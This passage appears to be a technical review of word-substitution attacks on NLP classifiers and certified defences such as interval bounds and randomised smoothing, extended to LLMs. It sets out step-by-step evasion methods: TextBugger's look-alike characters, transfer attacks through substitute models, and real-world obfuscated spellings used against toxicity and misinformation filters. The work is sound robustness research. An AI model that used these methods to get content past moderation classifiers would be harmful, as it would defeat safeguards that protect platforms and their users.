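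| Allowed words | Range of first number | Range of second number | Range of score from the box | Actual scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great (3, 1), good (2, 0) | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 and 2 |
| film (1, 1), movie (1, 1.5) | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0 | 0 and −0.5 |

The lowest possible total from the boxes is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This is above 0, so we know without testing them that the model labels all four versions positive.

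The lowest total that any version gets is 1.5. The box gives a lower figure because it includes the point (2, 1), which combines the first number of "good" with the second number of "great" and doesn't correspond to any word. If the model required a total above 1, it would still label every version positive, but the boxes would no longer be enough to prove it. A linear model doesn't need boxes, because one can look up the lowest-scoring substitute for each word, but a network with several layers does need them, and their extra width can grow at every layer.

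Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to have narrow ranges. They minimised a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst loss the ranges allowed. During training, they gradually widened the boxes from a single point to full size. They also added a layer that rearranged the word vectors so that substitutes fitted into smaller boxes. Without this layer, certified accuracy on their development data never exceeded 52.2%.

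The table shows results for a convolutional network on 1,000 IMDB reviews.

| Training | Accuracy under the Genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| With interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews on which a network withstands every allowed change lies between the two columns, because an attack may miss a harmful change and a proof may fail even when no allowed change is harmful. The columns differ by less than one percentage point for the network trained with interval bounds, but for the one trained on altered copies, the share could be anywhere from almost zero to 35%.

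The protection lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual, but checking all 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took over 3 hours. An LSTM had a certified accuracy of only 63.0%, probably because it processes text one word at a time and the ranges widen along the way.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, developed a similar method for attackers who may change only a few words or characters. A box around each word would be needlessly wide because it allows every word to change at once. Instead, they take the text's vectors after each possible single change and, to allow for up to δ changes, move each of these points δ times as far from the original. The region spanned by the original and the moved points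 contains every text the attacker could produce, and they calculate the first layer's ranges from its corners.

The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 2,951 versions with up to three typing errors, even if each error can only be a neighbouring key. Huang and colleagues' method covers all of them with the computation needed to run the network twice. They used shallow networks on SST and AG News, partly because shallow networks are easier to verify.

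### Randomised smoothing

Interval bounds haven't worked for BERT, whose many layers make the ranges too wide to prove anything. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, avoided the problem by treating the classifier as a black box. SAFER classifies many random versions of a text and takes the most common label:

1. For each word, build a pool of up to 100 related words. The pool comes from following chains of synonyms and keeping the closest words.
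2. Make a random version of the text by replacing every word with one drawn from its pool, which includes the word itself.
3. Classify the version, repeat many times and record the share of versions that receive each label.

The proof relies on the overlap between pools. If an attacker replaces "great" with "superb", SAFER draws from the pool for "superb" instead. When the two pools share 90% of their words, most random versions of the altered text could equally have come from the original, so the share of versions that receive each label can't change much.

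For each word, let q_i be the smallest overlap between its pool and the pool of any allowed substitute. If the attacker may change every word, no label's share can move by more than

q = 1 − (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_L),

where L is the number of words. The attack could lower the leading label's share by q and raise the runner-up's by q, so the label is safe if the leader is ahead by more than 2q.

Suppose a two-word text has overlaps of 0.90 and 0.95. Then q = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.145, and the lead must exceed 2q = 0.29. If the classifier labels 80% of the random versions positive and 20% negative, the lead is 0.60 and the certificate holds.

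Small differences between pools add up in long texts. For a 200-word review with an overlap of 0.99 for every word, q is 0.87 and no lead is large enough to certify the prediction. The method works on IMDB because many words have the same pool as all their substitutes. If a chain of synonyms contains 100 words or fewer, every word in it gets the whole chain as its pool, so swapping one for another has no effect on the random versions.

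Larger pools overlap more but blur the text. With a convolutional network on IMDB, Ye and colleagues got these results:

| Maximum pool size | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

BERT reached a certified accuracy of 87.35%. On Amazon reviews, the best certified accuracy in Ye and colleagues' comparison was only 24.9%, and interval bounds reached 14.0%.

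A finite number of random versions gives only an estimate of each label's share, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Certifying a text also takes many runs of the classifier. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, used 30,050 random draws per text to be at least 99.9% sure of each certificate. That is more than 26 times the average number of runs TextFooler needed to attack an IMDB review.

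Zhao and colleagues' method, CISS, combines the two approaches. A shallow network first converts the text into a vector, and interval bounds show how far any allowed substitution could move that vector. The method then adds random noise to the vector many times and passes each noisy copy to a classifier built on BERT. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and a share p of the copies gets the correct label, the label stays correct for any movement up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and p = 0.977, the vector can move a distance of about 2 without changing the label. Interval bounds are therefore needed only for the shallow network, and the noise provides the guarantee for the BERT classifier.

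### The same method with different synonym lists

Certified accuracy depends heavily on what an attacker may do. These are the IMDB scores from three papers:

| Method | Test by Jia and colleagues | Test by Ye and colleagues | Test by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, convolutional network | 74.2% | 79.7% | 68.6% |
| SAFER with BERT | – | 87.4% | 69.2% |
| CISS with BERT | – | – | 76.5% |

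Jia and colleagues allowed each word to be replaced by up to eight close neighbours, but removed substitutes to which a language model assigned a much lower probability in that sentence. Zhao and colleagues used the same list without this filter. Ye and colleagues built their own list, which Zhao and colleagues describe as simpler. Differences in training may explain some of the gaps, but SAFER's 18-point drop suggests that its original score depended a lot on the list used.

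### Growth bounds

Two more recent papers limit how sensitive a network is to changes in its word vectors. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a growth bound matrix (GBM). Each entry M_ij is an upper limit on how steeply output i can rise or fall as input j changes. If a substitution changes input j by δ_j, output i changes by at most

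Σ M_ij · |δ_j|, summed over all inputs j.

For example, if the limits for two inputs are 0.5 and 0.2 and the inputs change by 0.4 and 0.5, the output changes by at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3. Training adds the sum of the matrix's entries to the loss, which pushes the network towards lower sensitivity. Bouri and Saoud derive the matrix for LSTMs, convolutional networks and S4, a newer type of network that, like an LSTM, processes text in order.

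The follow-up, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly the slopes themselves change. It covers LSTMs and convolutional networks. The limit on the change in output i becomes

Σ M_ij · |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_ijk · |δ_j| · |δ_k|,

where T_ijk limits the second derivative for inputs j and k. The paper describes this as a tighter guarantee, but the first sum is already a valid limit, so adding a second positive term can only loosen it. Second derivatives could tighten the limit if the first sum used the network's actual slopes at the original text, instead of the steepest slopes anywhere. As defined, the new term may be useful as a training penalty but doesn't strengthen the proof.

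The results that both papers call "certified robust accuracy" are accuracies under particular attacks. For example, GBM's headline figure of 84.3% on IMDB is its accuracy under PSO, a population-based search attack. A stronger attack could lower that figure, and neither paper reports the share of reviews for which the classifier is proven robust.

The S-GBT figures also use a different denominator, the number of reviews that the network labelled correctly before the attack, so some exceed its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The table multiplies them by the original accuracy to convert them to a share of all reviews.

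| Network and method | No attack | PWWS | Genetic | PSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 76.0% | 75.9% |
| Convolutional, GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% |
| Convolutional, S-GBT as reported | 79.4% | 80.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% |
| Convolutional, S-GBT converted | 79.4% | 63.8% | 65.9% | 73.3% |
| Two-way LSTM, interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
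| Two-way LSTM, GBM | 89.6% | 76.8% | 77.8% | 84.3% |
| Two-way LSTM, S-GBT as reported | 88.4% | 86.1% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Two-way LSTM, S-GBT converted | 88.4% | 76.1% | 75.7% | 81.7% |

After conversion, S-GBT does worse than GBM in every column, assuming the GBM figures count all reviews, as Bouri and Saoud's description of a random test sample implies. GBM looks useful as an uncertified defence, since it kept accuracy on unaltered reviews about as high as ordinary training did. It also trained the LSTM more than 11 times faster than interval bounds did. S4 remained much weaker, with 49.4% accuracy under PWWS and 42.6% under PSO.

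Turning GBM into a certificate would take further work. For the LSTM, Bouri and Saoud calculate the matrix only for the last step in each direction, so it doesn't measure how replacing an earlier word affects the final result. The matrices also exclude the layer that produces the label. Halving all of a network's internal values and doubling the weights in that last layer would halve the matrix but leave every prediction as easy to change as before.

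Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler with BERT's word vectors, compared with 92.1% without an attack. BERT recalculates the vectors of surrounding words when one word changes, and the training penalty doesn't limit that effect, so this result needs independent confirmation.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers only the changes on its list. Ye and colleagues certified an accuracy of 87.35% for SAFER on IMDB, but Bouri and Saoud list its accuracy under TextFooler as 9.5%, and Li and colleagues' figure, though higher, was still below 50%. Neither result contradicts the certificate, because TextFooler used substitutes outside SAFER's list. In the list that Jia and colleagues used, 24,389 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary had no substitutes at all.

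Paraphrasing is usually outside the proof too, because it adds, removes and reorders words. CISS scored 74.4% on IMDB when Zhao and colleagues tested it against an attack that restructured sentences as well as replacing words. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to such attacks.

Mistakes in the list also become part of the guarantee. If the list treats "fine" and "mediocre" as synonyms, a certified classifier has to give the same label whichever word appears. Chains of synonyms make these mistakes worse. When Jia and colleagues followed every chain to its end, 19,122 words fell into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER uses chains to build its pools, and Zhao and colleagues blame the resulting links between unrelated words for lowering its accuracy on unaltered text from 96% to 82%. *Text-CRS* (2023) partly addresses this by drawing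 close synonyms more often than distant ones.

On a new topic, one can still prove that the listed substitutions won't change the classifier's label for a text, but that label may be wrong. Certified accuracy on film reviews therefore gives no guarantee about certified accuracy on tweets.

### Fake news detectors and large language models

The closest result to a certified fake news detector seems to be in *CERT-ED* (2024), which certifies classifiers against insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. One of its datasets, SatNews, is for detecting satirical news and has articles averaging 385 words. In one setting, the classifier was 93.2% accurate on unaltered articles, and its predictions were typically guaranteed to stay the same under up to about five edits. By comparison, TextFooler changed about 100 words in each article of the Kaggle fake news dataset, although those articles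 were more than twice as long.

For fake news detectors, a guarantee that covers more edits isn't always better. A detector that provably keeps its label after any five edits will also keep it when those edits insert "not" or change a date and make a true report false. A detector that relies on a publisher's house style might be easy to certify, because small edits leave most of the style in place.

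Smoothing can be applied to large language models because it needs only their answers. *CluCERT* (2025) does this by masking some words and replacing them with similar ones, then taking the most common answer. For a text classifier, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) requires the correct label's probability under random changes to stay at or above one half for every text within the allowed distance. The main obstacle is the amount of computation. If a model needed as many random samples as CISS, certifying one 300-token review would mean processing about 9 million tokens.

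## Evidence from live services, contests and text found online

In nearly all the attacks described so far, researchers targeted a classifier they had trained or downloaded themselves. In a few studies closer to real use, researchers attacked commercial services, ran contests to mislead other people's classifiers, or collected altered spellings that people had posted online.

### Commercial sentiment services in 2018

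Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, attacked nine online sentiment services, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as a ready-trained model from Facebook called fastText. They assumed no knowledge of the models or their training data, but the services returned confidence scores. The attack works as follows:

1. Submit each sentence of the review on its own. Ignore sentences whose label differs from the whole review's, and start with the one that gets the highest confidence.
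2. Rank the words of that sentence by deletion, as TextFooler does.
3. Try up to five changes to the most important word: adding a space, dropping a letter, swapping two letters, inserting a look-alike or neighbouring character, or substituting a similar word. Keep the most harmful change and go on to the next word until the label flips.

Amazon's sentiment service labelled a review that called a film "terrible" and its script "really weak" as negative, with 100% confidence. An attack then put a space inside "weak" and replaced letters in "terrible" and "unfortunately" with look-alike characters. The service labelled the altered review positive with 89% confidence.

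The table shows results on IMDB reviews for the five systems that Li and colleagues also tested with a spelling checker.

| System | Accuracy before the attack | Attack success rate | Words changed | Success rate after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 85.3% | 70.1% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM | 89.6% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft | 89.6% | 100.0% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
| Amazon | 75.3% | 100.0% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
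| fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 5.0% | 21.1% |

Across all ten systems, the attack's success rate ranged from 65.7% to 100% on IMDB and from 65.5% to 98.8% on the shorter MR extracts. Microsoft's spelling checker removed most of the effect. However, it seems to have corrected the texts only after the attack had finished changing them, whereas Pruthi and colleagues let their attack search against the checker and the classifier together. The checker corrected fewer than 10% of word substitutions, so an attacker who searched this way could use more of them.

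Crowd workers labelled 94.9% of a sample of altered texts correctly, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts, so the changes usually left the correct label intact. The sample mixed reviews with toxic comments, so these figures are not for reviews alone. TextBugger may also need to make more changes on other data. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, reports tests in which TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average.

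Li and colleagues report the time per review, from 5 to 134 seconds on the online services, but not the number of queries, which can be roughly estimated from their procedure. For a review of ten sentences and 200 words, ranking takes 10 queries for the sentences and at most 200 for the words. Changing 18 words adds up to 90 more, for a total of about 300. On Amazon's service, where about three changes were enough, the attack could have needed fewer than 50 queries if all the changes were in one sentence.

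These rates probably no longer apply. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem in their next versions, and they have probably replaced their models since. Later tests covered fewer services. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports an 80% success rate against Google's sentiment service, using spellings collected online. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on services from Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud, using texts prepared on other models.

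### Two contests

In a 2017 contest called Build It Break It, four teams edited sentences from film reviews to mislead six sentiment classifiers. The teams had seen the classifiers' answers to other sentences. An original sentence and its edited version counted as a pair, and a pair "broke" a classifier if the classifier labelled only one of the two correctly. Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* that 24% to 29% of the pairs broke each classifier. Changing "a little too willing" to "just willing enough" broke all six.

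The two teams that relied on linguistic knowledge did better overall than the two that generated edits automatically. The organisers found some of the labels questionable, and the classifiers predate BERT.

In 2024, six teams took part in InCrediblAE, a larger contest about misinformation, and attacked three classifiers on five datasets (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*). Four datasets came from the BODEGA benchmark. The fifth contained tweets about COVID-19, and the classifiers had to decide whether each tweet supported a known false claim.

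Two of the victim models were the LSTM and BERT classifiers from BODEGA. The organisers kept the third secret until a week before the deadline. It was a RoBERTa classifier that they had trained on adversarial examples from BERT-ATTACK to make it more robust. The teams could query every model and see its scores, so the contest tested attacks on an unfamiliar model, but not attacks made without this access.

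The organisers ranked the teams by their average BODEGA score over all 15 combinations of dataset and victim. The score combines changed decisions with automatic measures of similarity. They then had people judge whether 100 successful examples from each team's attack on the undisclosed victim in the fact-checking task had kept their meaning. The last column of the table is the share of decisions changed multiplied by the share of examples that kept their meaning.

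| Team | Main method | Average BODEGA score | Queries per text, fact-checking | Decisions changed, fact-checking | Meaning kept | Changed with meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Several word-substitution attacks | 0.75 | Not recorded | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | Words suggested by a language model | 0.71 | 499 | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters and split words | 0.49 | 91 | 100% | 62% | 62% |
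| Palöri | Words suggested by a language model | 0.48 | 118 | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Changed characters and words | 0.38 | 201 | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 0.35 | 43 | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Human evaluation nearly reversed the ranking. The two leading teams changed every classifier decision, but usually by changing the text's meaning. The automatic measure of meaning preservation barely reflected this, with scores of 0.82 for OpenFact and 0.89 for SINAI on the same task.

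In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues (2024) examined some of their own successful changes and found that only about 15% fully preserved the meaning. About half introduced false information, such as turning a "professional athlete" into a "professional maid". About a quarter reversed the original statement, as when "Grease did not have a soundtrack" became "Grease did include a soundtrack". If the evidence stays the same after such a change, the classifier may be right to change its answer.

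Lewoniewski and colleagues point out that their texts averaged six sentences, so most of each text was intact. This defence is weak for fact-checking but more reasonable for long news articles. The organisers judged meaning only in the fact-checking task, so the reversal may not hold for the other four tasks.

The extra training gave the undisclosed victim some protection against BERT-ATTACK, the attack it had trained on. BERT-ATTACK changed 32% of this victim's decisions on propaganda and 67% on partisan news, compared with 70% and 96% of BERT's. OpenFact's attacks still changed 93% and 99% of the undisclosed victim's decisions on these tasks. Some of the difference between victims may be due to RoBERTa itself, since the contest included no RoBERTa victim without the extra training.

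### Spellings that people wrote online

SINAI's look-alike characters fooled a classifier without changing the meaning, but a program can often convert such characters back. Le and colleagues collected alterations from real posts to find ones that are harder to undo. They chose nine sources likely to contain offensive language, including Reddit, Wikipedia discussions, news comments and search queries, and gathered 18.3 million texts from them.

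To find different spellings of the same word, they adapted Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, so "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Their version also reads "0" as "o" and "@" as "a", and can keep more than one opening letter. It gives "Democrats" and "demokRATs" the same code, DE5263. For a given word, the program looks up others with the same code and keeps those within a set number of character edits.

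This produced more than 600,000 spellings. People wrote all of them, but the matching was automatic, so the collection probably includes ordinary typing errors and some unrelated words. It also can't show why someone chose a spelling, and "DemocRATs", for example, may be an insult aimed at readers rather than an attempt to get past a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a later database of such spellings, therefore distinguishes these spellings from adversarial examples.

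People alter words in more varied ways than most attack programs do. They capitalise part of a word, hyphenate it ("de-pres-sion"), repeat letters ("diiirty") or spell it as it sounds ("republikan"). Le and colleagues had several programs alter about 3,000 offensive words, then searched 34 million news comments for the altered spellings. Only 7.1% of TextBugger's spellings and 0.27% of DeepWordBug's appeared there, compared with 55.7% of the spellings collected from people, partly because some of those came from other news comments.

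The researchers then used the collected spellings in an attack that ranks words and tries replacements as TextBugger does. The attacked classifiers detected toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the three tasks, with and without a cleaning step that removed accents, converted look-alike characters and corrected spelling. The VIPER attack swaps letters for accented versions.

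| Attack | BERT | BERT with cleaning | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER | 7% | 11% | 100% | 11% |
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| Collected spellings | 75% | 63% | 85% | 84% |
| Collected spellings and TextBugger | 89% | 83% | 92% | 91% |

Cleaning the text nearly stopped DeepWordBug and might nearly stop an attack like SINAI's. The collected spellings beat TextBugger only against RoBERTa, which distinguishes capital letters from small ones. The version of BERT in this test ignores capitals, so it treats "democRATs" the same as "democrats". The paper's headline rates of 83% and 91% are for the two attacks combined, after cleaning.

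These rates come from tests that used real spellings, but a program chose which words to alter. That choice made a large difference in tests on Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. Le and colleagues tested it on 200 toxic comments and reported its precision, which here probably means the share it recognised as toxic, since all the comments were toxic. Precision fell from 0.95 to 0.90 when they altered a random quarter of the words in each comment, and to 0.82 when they altered half. When the combined attack chose the words, it fell to 0.12.

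Someone who misspells a few words by guesswork should therefore succeed much less often than these attacks did. None of these experiments measures how often people get altered text past a working filter.

Le and colleagues collected more real spellings from a separate set of news comments and trained BERT on them, which cut the success rate of attacks using the original collection from 75% to about 35%. Against a classifier that took only the sound codes as input, the rate was about 10%. That classifier failed against the combined attack, however, because many of TextBugger's changes alter the sound of a word.

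### Limits on a real attacker

The strongest results in the 2024 contest took far more queries than most attackers could send. TextTrojaners needed an average of 15,458 queries per rumour thread against the undisclosed classifier, and even DeepWordBug, a simple attack that the organisers ran for comparison, needed about 230. If a social network allows 10 to 100 posts a day, as the earlier estimates suggest, an attacker with one account would need at least five months to send 15,458 queries for a single thread. The organisers recommend limiting access to a classifier as a first barrier.

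A social network is also unlikely to show its classifier's scores, and Liu and colleagues note that attacks using only predicted labels still need many queries.

An attacker can avoid both problems by training a substitute model, searching for changes that fool it and submitting only the finished text to the target. Li and colleagues tried this with three simple classifiers they had trained. Texts that fooled one of these also fooled the Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon or fastText classifier 14.5% to 39.5% of the time, far less often than direct attacks did.

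Even these figures may be too high. Amazon's service mislabelled 24.7% of IMDB reviews before any attack, and the transferred texts succeeded against it 19.0% to 25.1% of the time. If the success rates include reviews that the service would have got wrong anyway, ordinary error could account for most of the successes.

Liu and colleagues improve on this approach by searching against several substitute models at once:

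1. Combine the models' scores using many different sets of weights, since nobody knows which model most resembles the victim.
2. For each set of weights, replace words with synonyms until the text has changed more than the final limit allows. Then restore the original words that matter least.
3. Estimate which of the resulting texts are most likely to fool an unfamiliar model, and submit only those.

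They report higher success rates than earlier transfer attacks, on both standard datasets and the two commercial services. They count an attack as successful if any submitted version fools the victim, which is reasonable because someone spreading a story needs only one version to get through. If each version had an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance of at least one in ten passing would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The real chance would probably be lower, because versions of the same story are unlikely to be independent and ten near-copies might attract a moderator's attention.
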